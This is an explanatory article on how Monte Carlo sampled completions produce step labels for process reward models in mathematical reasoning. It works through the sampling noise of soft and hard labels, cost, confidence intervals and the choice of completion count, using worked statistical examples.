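# Monte Carlo step labels for process reward models: how many sampled completions are needed and what sampling noise does

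## How step labels are made by sampling completions

A process reward model (PRM) scores each step of a written solution, usually a large language model's step-by-step answer to a mathematics problem. Each score is a number between 0 and 1 that represents how likely the step is to be right. An outcome reward model (ORM) gives the whole solution a single score. Researchers use both kinds of model to pick the best of several sampled solutions and to supply the reward when they train a language model by reinforcement learning.

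A script can easily make labels for an ORM by comparing each solution's final answer with the known answer and recording 1 for a match or 0 otherwise. But these labels don't show where a failed solution went wrong, and a solution with faulty reasoning still gets a 1 if its final answer is correct. This is common on hard problems. In *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), human experts read model-written solutions with correct final answers. They found a wrong step in 3.5% of those for GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and in 51.8% of those for Omni-MATH, a set of Olympiad-level problems.

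Step scores can also correct a ranking that an ORM gets backwards. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) shows a hand-picked example with two solutions to a Hungarian national exam question about the 13th term of an arithmetic sequence. The ORM gave 0.84 to the solution that ended in −8 and 0.73 to the one that ended in the correct answer, −18. The PRM gave the wrong solution 0.99 for its first step, 0.53 for its second, which contains an arithmetic error, and 0.38 for later steps.

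### Labels from people

A PRM needs a label for every step it trains on, and the final answer does not supply one. The first large set of step labels, PRM800K (2023), came from human experts. It contains about 800,000 labels on GPT-4's solutions to competition problems from the MATH dataset. The labellers marked steps as good, neutral or bad, looking for the first error in each solution. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) calls the quality of this work satisfactory but its cost prohibitive, and cost is the reason researchers usually give for turning to automatic labels.

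Prices for human step labels are harder to find, but *VisualPRM* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) gives one for problems that combine an image with text. Thirteen people labelled 26,950 steps in three days, at about 37 dollars per person per day, or roughly five cents a step. The same group's automatically labelled training set has about 2 million steps, and labelling it by hand at that pace would have taken about 2,900 person-days and cost a little over 100,000 dollars. Harder mathematics also needs annotators with rarer skills. Zheng and colleagues recruited annotators with doctoral-level training for their 3,400 solutions, and still had to give them reference solutions because many of the problems were difficult even for them.

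### The sampling recipe

The automatic method replaces the human reader with repeated attempts to finish the solution. It goes like this:

1. Take a problem with a known final answer.
2. Have a language model write several solutions to it.
3. Split each solution into steps, most simply at the blank lines.
4. Cut a solution off after one of its steps. The problem together with the steps up to the cut is a *prefix*.
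5. Have a language model continue from the prefix to a final answer, N separate times. Each continuation is a *completion* (many papers say "rollout"), and the model that writes them is the *completer*.
6. Compare the N final answers with the known one and count the matches. That count is K.
7. Do the same for the prefix that ends at every other step.

The comparison in the sixth step must treat 1/2 and 0.5 as the same answer. In *Process Supervision for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Monte Carlo Net Information Gain*, Royer, Bhattacharjya and colleagues (2026) use a program that checks mathematical equivalence instead of matching characters, and they run unit tests for Python problems. The recipe requires some check of this kind, which is why it has mostly been used for mathematics and code.

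Behind the count K there is a probability. For a given completer and a given prefix, the success rate is

q = Pr(a completion reaches the right final answer | the problem and the steps so far).

Nobody can observe q directly. The fraction K/N estimates it, and as Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, point out, a second round of N completions from the same prefix could easily give a different K. Two kinds of label come out of the count:

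soft label = K/N

hard label = 1 if K ≥ 1, and 0 if K = 0

The soft label is the fraction of the N sampled completions that succeed, and the hard label marks the prefix as sound if at least one succeeds. Some researchers have tried higher thresholds for the hard label, but one success is usually enough.

Terms and notation vary between papers. Wang, Li and colleagues write "soft estimation" and "hard estimation", while Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision*, write "soft label" and "hard label". *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) has the same two formulas, with the hard label as the maximum over the individual outcomes, but uses K for the number of completions sampled.

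### A worked example

Suppose a language model is asked how much money a baker takes in after making 6 trays of 12 rolls, burning 8 rolls, and selling the rest in bags of 4 for 3 dollars a bag. The right answer is 48 dollars, but the model writes a four-step solution with an error in the third step, where 64 ÷ 4 should be 16. With N = 8, the completions might come out as follows (outcomes invented for illustration).

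| Prefix ends after | Final answers of the eight completions | K | Soft label | Hard label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1: 6 × 12 = 72 rolls | 48, 48, 54, 48, 48, 192, 48, 48 | 6 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Step 2: 72 − 8 = 64 rolls left | 48, 48, 48, 48, 192, 48, 48, 48 | 7 | 0.875 | 1 |
| Step 3: 64 ÷ 4 = 14 bags | 42, 42, 42, 56, 42, 42, 42, 42 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Step 4: 14 × 3 = 42 dollars | 42, 42, 42, 42, 42, 42, 42, 42 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

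The wrong answers come from the completer's mistakes. A completion that does not subtract the burnt rolls ends at 54, and one that charges 3 dollars per roll instead of per bag ends at 192. Steps 1 and 2 are equally correct, but their soft labels differ, partly by chance, since each label comes from only eight samples, and partly because less work remains after step 2. No steps remain after step 4, so checking the final answer directly would give the same label without sampling.

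In this example, the hard labels are all right, and the first 0 falls on the first wrong step. But if one of the eight completions from step 3 had redone the division and arrived at 48, K would be 1, the soft label would be 0.125 and the hard label would be 1, so the wrong step would count as correct. Completers sometimes repair errors in this way, and they sometimes fail from a correct prefix.

Papers differ on what to do with the steps after the first one labeled 0. Zhang and colleagues delete them from the training data, arguing that their validity no longer matters once an error has occurred. Wang, Gao and colleagues keep them all.

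Training then looks much like training any classifier. The PRM reads the problem and the steps in order, and at a marker after each step t it outputs a score rₜ. With yₜ as the label, hard or soft, the usual loss is the cross-entropy

L = −Σₜ [yₜ log rₜ + (1 − yₜ) log(1 − rₜ)].

Zhang and colleagues use this loss for hard labels and mean squared error for soft labels. At each marker the PRM receives only the prefix, so it has to predict the label without the N completions used to compute it.

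### Math-Shepherd and the datasets after it

The recipe in this form dates to *Math-Shepherd*, in December 2023. Wang, Li and colleagues took the idea from Monte Carlo tree search, which game-playing programs use to value a position by playing it out many times. They defined the quality of a step as "its potential to deduce the correct answer". This definition concerns what can follow the step, and a human labeller would be answering a somewhat different question.

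To build the data, they briefly trained language models of 7 and 13 billion parameters on the training problems of GSM8K and MATH, then sampled 15 solutions per problem from each model. After removing duplicates, they labelled every step with N = 8, using LLemma-7B, a mathematics model, as the completer. This gave about 170,000 solutions for GSM8K and 270,000 for MATH. They trained their PRM on the hard labels for convenience, because two special tokens for "has potential" and "no potential" let them use an ordinary language-model training pipeline unchanged.

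Later groups changed the completer, the way they split solutions and the choice of problems far more than they changed N. Luo and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, split each solution into up to 16 pieces of similar length, ignoring sentence boundaries, and kept N at 8. Zhang and colleagues, of Alibaba's Qwen team, collected about 500,000 problems with six to eight solutions each and also sampled 8 completions per step. *SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025) used 8 as well, but with much smaller completers, the smallest with 1.5 billion parameters. Wang, Gao and colleagues doubled N to 16 for their VisualPRM400K dataset, with four solutions per question.

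| Dataset | Year | N | Size | Labels used in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd (Wang, Li and colleagues) | 2023 | 8 | about 440,000 solutions | hard |
| OmegaPRM (Luo and colleagues) | 2024 | 8 | 1.5 million step labels | soft, for the main results |
| Qwen team's data (Zhang and colleagues) | 2025 | 8 | 3 million samples in the largest version | hard and soft, compared |
| VisualPRM400K (Wang, Gao and colleagues) | 2025 | 16 | about 400,000 solutions, 2 million steps | hard |
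| SCAN-Pro (Ding and colleagues) | 2025 | 8 | 197,000 solutions | hard, with soft values near the first error |

A later version of the VisualPRM data, v1.1, is now a common testbed for work on label noise. *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026) counts 565,096 solutions in its full training set. Li and colleagues chose v1.1 because it includes the count K out of 16 for each prefix, so they could train on the counts instead of a precomputed fraction.

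### What the labels cost

Ding and colleagues calculate that labeling a ten-step solution with N = 8 completions per step takes 8 × 10 = 80 completions. Skipping the last step, which already contains the answer, reduces the total to 72.

The number of completions understates how fast the cost grows, because each completion has to write out the rest of the solution. Suppose all steps have the same length and a completion is about as long as the part it replaces. Then a completion from step 1 writes nine steps, one from step 2 writes eight, and so on down to none:

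8 × (9 + 8 + … + 1 + 0) = 8 × 45 = 360 steps of new text.

Labelling one solution therefore requires generating as much text as 36 new solutions. For M steps, the total is N × M(M − 1)/2 generated steps, so doubling N doubles the total, and going from ten steps to twenty slightly more than quadruples it. Royer and colleagues likewise describe the computation required by the *Math-Shepherd* method as quadratic in the number of steps.

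Measured compute times fit this pattern. *Cliff Tokens* (2026), a study of where mathematical reasoning goes wrong, reports using about 4,047 A100 GPU-hours to estimate success rates along 1,610 reasoning traces. The traces for GSM1K, a set of easy word problems, took a little over half a GPU-hour each. The much longer traces for the AIME 2025 competition took about seven and a half GPU-hours each.

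Dataset builders try to limit how many completions they sample. Wang, Gao and colleagues merge steps so that no solution has more than 12, but their 2 million steps at N = 16 would still need about 32 million completions. Ding and colleagues sample completions only for solutions with a wrong final answer. If the model usually solves the problem, they label every step of a solution with a correct final answer as correct. Using this method and the 1.5-billion-parameter completer, they produced 101,000 training solutions in 174 GPU-hours. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) describes a dataset, Epic50k, whose solutions average ten steps. Building it took about 260 hours on four A100s, even with a search that skips most of the steps.

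### Two tests of a trained PRM

Best-of-n is the older of the two standard tests. A language model writes n whole solutions to each test problem, the PRM scores them, and the solution with the highest score counts as the answer. The result is the percentage of problems answered correctly. (The small n counts whole solutions and has nothing to do with N, the number of completions per prefix.)

A PRM scores each step separately, so the tester must combine the step scores to compare whole solutions. *Math-Shepherd* takes the lowest score, Zhang and colleagues multiply the scores, and *VisualPRM* averages them. The choice of method can change which solution ranks higher. A solution with step scores 0.9, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.8 has a higher average than one with four scores of 0.7 (0.725 against 0.7), but a lower minimum and a lower product.

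It helps to compare the results with majority voting, which picks the most frequent final answer without a reward model, and with the share of problems for which at least one of the n solutions is right, which is the highest score any PRM can reach. When Ding and colleagues sampled eight solutions per problem from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct on four benchmarks, voting averaged 68.7% and this ceiling averaged 75.7%, so a PRM could improve on voting by at most seven points. The test also gives full credit for a right answer reached by wrong steps, and its results depend heavily on the model that generated the solutions.

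ProcessBench tests the steps directly. Zheng and colleagues collected 3,400 solutions, written by twelve language models, to problems from GSM8K, MATH, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. For each solution, annotators identified the earliest wrong step or judged the whole solution correct. Three annotators out of at most five had to agree, and the team discarded about 30% of the solutions because they didn't. The team asked only for the first error because later steps are hard to judge. For example, a line of algebra can be valid but start from a wrong value of x.

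On this test, a PRM's predicted error is the first step that scores below a threshold. If no step does, the prediction is "all correct". *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) sets the threshold at 0.5. For two of the PRMs in their original comparison, Zheng and colleagues instead chose the threshold that worked best on the GSM8K problems.

The score, F1, combines two accuracies. One is the share of erroneous solutions in which the PRM picks exactly the right step, so that a prediction one step late counts as a miss. The other is the share of correct solutions that it passes as correct. F1 is their harmonic mean:

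F1 = 2 × A(erroneous) × A(correct) / (A(erroneous) + A(correct)).

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers. Zhang and colleagues trained a PRM on the public *Math-Shepherd* data. On the OlympiadBench part, it accepted 93.8% of the correct solutions but located the error in only 7.4% of the erroneous ones. The ordinary average of these is 50.6, but the F1 is 2 × 7.4 × 93.8 / 101.2 = 13.7. A PRM that accepted every solution would get an F1 of 0. Papers usually report the average of the four F1 scores, one for each source of problems.

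VisualProcessBench, with 2,866 solutions, is the counterpart to ProcessBench for PRMs that also take images as input. A model has to mark every wrong step, not only the first, because newer language models sometimes correct an error in a later step. Wang, Gao and colleagues average the F1 for correct steps and the F1 for wrong steps, so VisualProcessBench scores are not comparable with those from ProcessBench.

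## The sampling error of a success count

A soft label of 0.75 from eight completions is one of several labels that the same prefix could have produced. If the completions are independent and each has the same chance q of reaching the right answer, the spread of those labels can be calculated with elementary probability.

### The binomial model

Let Xᵢ be 1 if completion i succeeds and 0 if it fails. The mean of Xᵢ is q. Since Xᵢ can only be 0 or 1, Xᵢ² equals Xᵢ, and the variance is

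Var(Xᵢ) = q − q² = q(1 − q).

The count K is the sum of N such variables. Variances of independent variables add, so K has mean Nq and variance Nq(1 − q). Dividing K by N divides the mean by N and the variance by N²:

mean of K/N = q

variance of K/N = q(1 − q)/N

standard error of K/N = √(q(1 − q)/N).

The standard error is the typical distance between the soft label and q. The count itself follows the binomial distribution,

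Pr(K = k) = C(N, k) qᵏ(1 − q)ᴺ⁻ᵏ,

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose which k completions succeed. With q = 0.5 and N = 8, the soft label is exactly 0.5 only 27% of the time. It is 0.25 or lower, or 0.75 or higher, 29% of the time.

Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) prove this result for step labels in *Improving Value-based Process Verifier via Low-Cost Variance Reduction*. They also prove that K/N is the minimum-variance unbiased estimator of q, meaning that no other formula applied to the same N outcomes is right on average and less noisy. A less noisy estimate must either be biased or use other information, such as the counts at neighbouring steps. Unbiasedness concerns only how K/N estimates q, the success rate of one particular completer, and not how well q tracks the correctness of the steps.

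| N | Standard error at q = 0.5 | Standard error at q = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| 8 | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| 16 | 0.13 | 0.075 |
| 64 | 0.063 | 0.038 |
| 400 | 0.025 | 0.015 |

The standard error is proportional to 1/√N, so halving it takes four times as many completions, and doubling N from 8 to 16 reduces it by only 29%. The errors in the right-hand column are smaller in absolute terms but larger relative to q. At q = 0.1 and N = 8, the standard error is larger than q itself, and the soft label is 0 in 43% of cases.

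Most prefixes in real training sets are easier than this. *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* reports an average soft label of 0.857 over the 3.17 million steps of VisualPRM400K-v1.1, where N is 16. Since q(1 − q) is concave, its average over the steps cannot exceed its value at the average q, about 0.12. The root-mean-square standard error in that dataset is therefore at most 0.09. This average does not show that the noise is concentrated in prefixes with intermediate success rates.

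### Confidence intervals for q

The standard error depends on q, but a labeller knows only K and N and must infer from them which values of q are plausible. A 95% confidence interval is a range computed by a rule that captures the true value in 95% of repetitions, so across many prefixes, about one interval in twenty would miss its q.

The textbook interval for q is K/N ± 1.96 standard errors, with K/N replacing q in the standard error formula. It works badly with eight completions. For K = 7 it runs from 0.65 to 1.10, although a probability cannot exceed 1. For K = 0 or K = 8, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval shrinks to a point, even though eight failures don't prove that success is impossible. *Discounted Beta-Bernoulli Reward Estimation* describes the same problem in reinforcement learning, where a group of sampled answers with identical rewards has an estimated variance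 of zero.

The Wilson interval avoids both problems by calculating the standard error at each candidate value instead. It keeps every value q₀ for which

|K/N − q₀| ≤ z√(q₀(1 − q₀)/N),

with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. Squaring both sides gives a quadratic equation in q₀, whose two solutions are the ends of the interval. NIST's *Confidence intervals*, a page of the US standards institute's statistics handbook, gives them in a form equivalent to

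[K/N + z²/(2N) ± z√((K/N)(1 − K/N)/N + z²/(4N²))] / (1 + z²/N).

For 4 successes in 8, the formula gives 0.22 to 0.78. Other counts give the following intervals:

| Soft label | 95% Wilson interval, N = 8 | 95% Wilson interval, N = 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 0.32 | 0 to 0.19 |
| 0.25 | 0.07 to 0.59 | 0.10 to 0.49 |
| 0.5 | 0.22 to 0.78 | 0.28 to 0.72 |
| 0.75 | 0.41 to 0.93 | 0.51 to 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.68 to 1 | 0.81 to 1 |

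In the baker's rolls example, the first two steps had 6 and 7 successes out of 8. Their intervals are 0.41 to 0.93 and 0.53 to 0.98, so the counts are not good evidence that the two success rates differ.

The choice of interval matters most where q is near 0 or 1. Under the binomial distribution with q = 0.1 and N = 8, the textbook interval contains q only 56% of the time, while the Wilson interval contains it 96% of the time. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested the methods on simulated benchmark results, where N is the number of questions but the mathematics is the same. They drew 100 true success rates uniformly between 0 and 1 and generated 200 datasets of each size (3, 10, 30 and 100) for each rate. Even at N = 100, the textbook 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. They recommend either the Wilson interval or a Bayesian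 interval with a uniform prior over q. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) found that the Wilson interval and a Bayesian alternative, the Jeffreys interval, gave the best balance of width and coverage on synthetic binary data.

A count of zero deserves its own calculation, because the only open question is how large q could still be. If the success rate is u, all N completions fail with probability (1 − u)ᴺ. Setting this to 0.05 and solving gives an exact one-sided 95% bound:

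u = 1 − 0.05^(1/N).

The exact one-sided 95% upper bound on q, the completer's success rate from a given prefix, is 0.31 for 0 successes in 8 completions and 0.17 for 0 in 16. For larger N it is close to 3/N. A prefix with q = 0.30 produces eight failures in eight completions 5.8% of the time. A one-sided version of the Wilson formula gives a bound of 0.25 for 0 in 8, which is too low, because a prefix with q = 0.26 would produce eight failures 9% of the time.

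### How many completions?

The answer depends on what the label is for.

**Estimating q to within a margin m.** The half-width of the textbook interval is z√(q(1 − q)/N). Setting this equal to m and solving for N gives the formula in Virginia Tech's *Behavior of Confidence Intervals for a Proportion*:

N = (z/m)² q(1 − q).

For a margin of 0.05 at 95% confidence, this is 385 completions at q = 0.5 and 139 at q = 0.1 or 0.9. Someone who knows nothing about q in advance has to plan for 0.5, the worst case. For the ten-step solution discussed earlier, 385 completions per step would require generating as much text as about 1,700 new solutions, compared with 36 at N = 8. A looser margin requires far fewer completions. At q = 0.5, 97 completions give ±0.1, 25 give ±0.2, and 8 give about ±0.35.

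**Telling two prefixes apart.** Suppose one step has q₁ = 0.5 and another has q₂ = 0.6. A test needs two settings: how often it may report a difference when none exists (conventionally 5%), and how often it should detect a real one (its power, conventionally 80%). These correspond to z-values of 1.96 and 0.84. *Impact of Sample Size and Its Estimation in Medical Research* gives the general formula for comparing two means. With binomial variances it becomes

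N = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [q₁(1 − q₁) + q₂(1 − q₂)] / (q₁ − q₂)².

The result is 385 completions for each of the two steps, or 770 in all. It matches the previous answer by coincidence. A slightly different formula in *Statistical primer*, which pools the two proportions for part of the calculation, gives 388 per step. Much of the required sample size comes from having two noisy counts. If one rate were already known to be exactly 0.5, the formula in NIST's *Sample sizes required* would give only 194 completions from the other prefix.

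The required N grows with the inverse square of the difference. Separating 0.5 from 0.55 takes about 1,560 completions per step, while separating 0.5 from 0.25 takes 55. With N = 8, the formula gives a smallest reliably detectable gap of nearly 0.6, such as a fall from 0.79 to 0.21, though this figure is rough because the normal approximation is poor for such small samples. If two steps have success rates of 0.5 and 0.6 and each gets eight completions, the better step gets the higher count only 56% of the time and the lower count 25% of the time, with ties otherwise.

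**Showing that q is above zero.** One success is enough, as long as the answer check is reliable. The question is how many attempts it takes to see one. The probability of at least one success is 1 − (1 − q)ᴺ, and for this to reach 95%,

N ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − q).

That means 5 completions at q = 0.5, 9 at 0.3, 29 at 0.1 and 299 at 0.01. The hard label relies on this task, which is much easier, and that is part of the reason an N of 8 can be useful at all. But no number of failures proves that q is zero, because failures only lower the upper bound on q.

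### Noise in the change from one step to the next

To blame a particular step for a failure, one has to compare the success rate before it with the success rate after it. Each of the two soft labels has its own sampling error, and if the completions from the two prefixes are independent, the variances add:

standard error of the change = √(q₁(1 − q₁)/N + q₂(1 − q₂)/N).

If the success probability q is 0.6 at both prefixes, the true change is zero. With N = 8 completions per prefix, the standard error is 0.17 for each label and 0.24 for the change between them.

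With eight completions, such a harmless step looks harmful, with a soft label that falls by 0.25 or more, whenever the second count is at least two below the first. The chance of this is 22%, the sum of the binomial probabilities of all such pairs of counts. The chance of a drop this large falls to about 10% at N = 16 and 0.3% at N = 64. It is also lower for easy prefixes, about 10% at q = 0.9 and N = 8.

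If q stays at 0.6 through all ten steps of a solution, sampling noise alone will produce, on average, two drops of 0.25 or more among the nine changes between neighbouring prefixes. Many of these drops reverse at the next step because neighbouring changes share a count, so a K that is low by chance produces a fall followed by a rise. When q is constant, the correlation between neighbouring changes is −0.5. A rebound is therefore weak evidence that the completer recovered from a mistake.

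Sampling noise can also hide a real drop in q. With N = 8, if a step lowers q from 0.6 to 0.35, the success count after the step will still equal or exceed the count before it about one time in five.

Long problems make the comparison harder. Li (2026), in *The Variance of Thought*, analyses a simplified chain of decisions in which one wrong choice makes success impossible. Suppose the completer makes the right choice at some point with probability a, and succeeds afterwards with probability q. The success rate is aq before the choice and q after it, so the right choice adds (1 − a)q. One completion estimates the later rate with a standard error of √(q(1 − q)). Even if the earlier rate is known exactly, the number of completions needed to make the gain as large as its standard error is

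N = (1 − q) / ((1 − a)²q).

With a = 0.8, this is 25 completions at q = 0.5, 225 at q = 0.1 and 2,475 at q = 0.01. These counts only make the signal as large as the noise, which is a low standard. When q is small, the gain shrinks in proportion to q but the standard error shrinks only roughly with √q, so the gain becomes harder to detect. And q falls quickly as the number of remaining decisions grows. For example, ten more choices, each with a 0.8 chance of success, give a success rate of 0.11.

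In this chain the wrong choice is easy to measure because every completion after it fails. Real completers sometimes repair errors, so the count for a real wrong step is noisy too. Still, on hard problems, wrong steps are plausibly easier to measure than correct ones. A correct early step and a wrong one may both produce 0 successes in 8 completions, and only a much larger sample would show that the correct step can lead to success.

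### When the binomial model fails

Li and colleagues build their PRM on the assumption that K is binomial given q. This is a good assumption for ordinary independent sampling, but mistakes in the labelling software can violate it in ways that can't be detected from the recorded K and N.

Sampling software uses a seed to generate the random numbers that select each token, so a script that submits the same prefix eight times with the same seed can get the same completion eight times. K is then either 0 or 8, and at q = 0.5 the standard error is 0.5 instead of 0.18. Comparing the texts of the completions is a better check for this problem than looking for a large number of extreme counts, since many prefixes have a q close to 0 or 1.

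Dependence can also be partial. In some tree searches, for example, several completions share the next step and branch only afterwards, so they tend to succeed or fail together. If every pair of completions from a prefix has correlation ρ, the variance becomes

q(1 − q)/N × [1 + (N − 1)ρ].

With ρ = 0.1, eight completions carry as much information as 4.7 independent ones, and sixteen as much as 6.4. The equivalent number never exceeds 1/ρ, here 10. Bowyer and colleagues studied an analogous problem in benchmarks with several questions about each passage. Intervals that ignored the grouping had the wrong coverage, and the standard correction for clusters also had the wrong coverage in small samples. Only a Bayesian model of the groups performed well at every sample size they tried.

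Identical completions can come from independent draws, often near the end of a solution, where there may be only one natural way to finish. Each still counts as a separate observation, so removing duplicates before counting would distort the soft label. If five of eight completions are the same correct text and the other three are wrong in different ways, the label should be 5/8, or 0.625, but deduplication would make it 1/4.

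Errors in answer matching change what the count measures. Sun and colleagues assume a reliable rule-based check. Suppose instead that the check rejects a fraction f of right answers and accepts a fraction g of wrong ones, independently for each completion. K is still binomial, but its success probability is

q′ = q(1 − f) + (1 − q)g,

and K/N converges to q′ as N grows. Sometimes a larger sample makes matters worse. If q = 0 and the check wrongly accepts 2% of wrong answers, a prefix with no chance of success gets at least one recorded success 15% of the time with eight completions, and 28% of the time with sixteen.

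## Hard labels: what one success in N completions means

A step gets a hard label of 1 if at least one of its N completions succeeds. The usual reason, given by Luo and colleagues, is that in logical reasoning, a prefix that leads to the right answer even once should count as correct. They add the condition "regardless of false positives", which sets aside prefixes that contain an error but still lead to the right answer. How much this condition matters depends on N.

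### The chance of a label of 1

A prefix gets a hard label of 0 only if all N completions fail, which happens with probability (1 − q)ᴺ, so

Pr(hard label = 1) = 1 − (1 − q)ᴺ.

If each completion from a prefix independently succeeds with probability q, the hard label is 1 with probability 1 − (1 − q)^N, which is also its average over repeated sampling. This average rises with N, so changing N changes what the hard label measures as well as how noisy it is. A prefix with q = 0.05 gets a label of 1 in 34% of cases at N = 8 and in 96% at N = 64, with the same completer. The soft label, which is the fraction of completions that succeed, averages q at any N, so extra completions only reduce its noise.

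| Success rate q | Label of 1 at N = 4 | N = 8 | N = 16 | N = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4% | 8% | 15% | 47% |
| 0.05 | 19% | 34% | 56% | 96% |
| 0.1 | 34% | 57% | 81% | 99.9% |
| 0.2 | 59% | 83% | 97% | over 99.9% |
| 0.4 | 87% | 98% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The two labels are equally likely when q = 1 − 0.5^(1/N), or roughly 0.7/N. That is 0.16 for N = 4, 0.083 for N = 8, 0.042 for N = 16 and 0.011 for N = 64. The hard label is therefore a noisy test of whether q exceeds a threshold, and doubling N roughly halves that threshold. As a result, hard labels from Math-Shepherd (N = 8) and VisualPRM400K (N = 16) have slightly different meanings.

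With unlimited sampling, every prefix with q above zero would get a 1. A language model that samples from its full distribution gives some probability to every text, including one that points out the error and restarts the solution, so almost every wrong prefix would get a 1. Some samplers discard unlikely tokens, which can make q exactly zero. Ding and colleagues, for example, sampled only from the most likely tokens that together hold 80% of the probability. Even then, a very large N would show only whether the completer can ever succeed, not whether the steps are right.

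### Two kinds of error and the best N

Suppose that completions from a correct prefix succeed at rate p, and that the completer rescues a wrong prefix at rate e, usually by redoing the faulty step. Then

false negative rate = (1 − p)ᴺ

false positive rate = 1 − (1 − e)ᴺ.

More completions lower the false negative rate and raise the false positive rate. If a share w of the prefixes is wrong, the fraction of wrong labels is

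(1 − w)(1 − p)ᴺ + w[1 − (1 − e)ᴺ].

To find the N that minimises this, consider the effect of one more completion. It can change the label only if the first N all failed. It then corrects a false negative with probability (1 − w)(1 − p)ᴺp and creates a false positive with probability w(1 − e)ᴺe. Another completion is worth adding as long as the first of these is larger. Setting them equal and solving for N gives

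N = ln[(1 − w)p / (we)] / ln[(1 − e)/(1 − p)],

rounded up to a whole number. With equal shares of correct and wrong prefixes, p = 0.5 and e = 0.05, this is ln 10 / ln 1.9 = 3.6, so the best N is 4. With p = 0.2 it is 8.07, so the best N is 9. Treating N as continuous and setting the derivative to zero gives 4.1 and 8.6, which round to the same answers.

| p | e | Best N | Wrong labels at best N | At N = 8 | At N = 64 |
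|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 4 | 12% | 17% | 48% |
| 0.2 | 0.05 | 9 | 25% | 25% | 48% |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 6 | 4% | 4% | 24% |
| 0.2 | 0.01 | 15 | 9% | 12% | 24% |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 1 | 15% | 42% | 50% |

At N = 64 and e = 0.05, the labels are barely better than coin flips because nearly every prefix gets a 1. The last row represents a strong completer that usually succeeds and often repairs errors. Its hard labels are most accurate with a single completion, and using eight nearly triples the error. More completions would always help if e were zero, but the labels would carry no information at any N if e were as high as p.

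The best N also depends on w. With p = 0.5 and e = 0.05, it rises from 4 to 8 if only one prefix in ten is wrong, and 3.7% of the labels are then wrong. That rate is low partly because wrong prefixes are rare. Labeling every prefix 1 would make only 10% of the labels wrong, and at N = 8 a third of the wrong prefixes still get a label of 1. Real training sets can be even more lopsided. *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* reports that only 3.57% of the steps in VisualPRM400K-v1.1 have a label of 0. For teaching a PRM what errors look like, an error rate that weights correct and wrong prefixes equally is a more useful standard than the overall share of wrong labels.

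These calculations use one p and one e for the whole dataset, but p might be close to 1 on easy problems and 0.05 on hard ones. An N that suits one prefix can therefore be far too large or too small for another.

### How strong the evidence from one success is

Hard labels treat one success in eight like eight in eight. Bayes' rule shows how different the evidence is. Given exactly one success, the odds that the prefix is wrong are

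we(1 − e)ᴺ⁻¹ / [(1 − w)p(1 − p)ᴺ⁻¹].

In this example, half of the prefixes are correct, and a completion reaches the right answer with probability p = 0.5 from a correct prefix and e = 0.05 from a wrong one. If exactly one of N = 8 completions succeeds, the prefix is wrong with probability 90%, because a correct prefix would almost always produce more than one success. With two successes, the probability falls to 32%. On a harder problem with p = 0.2, a single success is much weaker evidence of an error, and the prefix is wrong with probability 45% after one success and 15% after two.

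One success in sixteen completions is weaker evidence that the prefix is correct than one in eight, because it comes with eight more failures. At p = 0.2, the probability that the prefix is wrong is 77%. A label of 1 that rests on a single success therefore becomes less trustworthy as N grows.

*Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* calls such labels "pseudo-positives" and offers some evidence that they do harm. The researchers built two subsets of the VisualPRM data, where N is 16, each with a quarter of the solutions. One took the solutions with the lowest average soft labels, and the other gave priority to solutions with both correct and wrong steps. The two had similar shares of steps labelled 0 (12.6% and 11.0%), but the average soft label was 0.60 in the low-scoring subset and 0.72 in the mixed one. The PRM trained on the mixed subset did better on VisualProcessBench.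 This comparison does not isolate the effect of false positives, since low-scoring solutions also tend to come from harder problems. Both PRMs did better than one trained on a random quarter of the solutions, where only 3.6% of the steps were labelled 0, so the shortage of wrong steps seems to have done more harm than the doubtful positives.

### Errors over a whole solution

A small false negative rate per step can become a large one per solution. A correct step with q = 0.4 gets a 0 with probability 0.6⁸, or 1.7%, at N = 8. For a solution with ten such steps, the chance of at least one false negative is

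1 − (1 − 0.6⁸)¹⁰ = 16%.

If a correct solution has ten steps and a completion from each step succeeds with probability q = 0.4, the chance that at least one step is wrongly labelled 0 is 75% at N = 4 and 0.3% at N = 16. On a harder problem, with q = 0.2 throughout, it is 84% at N = 8. In real solutions q usually rises towards the end, so false negatives are concentrated in the early steps. If the dataset builder deletes everything after the first 0, as Zhang and colleagues do, these early errors remove the most steps.

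False positives can move the first 0 later than the actual error. Suppose a solution goes wrong at some step, and each completion from that step or a later one still has a 0.05 probability of reaching the correct answer. With N = 8, the first 0 falls on the step with the error 66% of the time, one step late 22% of the time, and later still or nowhere the remaining 11%. With N = 64, it falls on the step with the error only 4% of the time. Ding and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared hard labels from eight completions with the human labels in ProcessBench. On problems the completer usually solved, hard labels that misplaced the error mostly put it too late, and larger displacements were less common.

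### Math-Shepherd's check against human labels

For the original *Math-Shepherd* paper, Wang, Li and colleagues labelled 160 steps from the GSM8K training set by hand and compared them with automatic labels from several completers. With LLaMA2-70B as the completer, the accuracy of the hard labels rose to 86% at N = 4 and then declined as N increased. *Math-Shepherd* attributes the decline to false positives.

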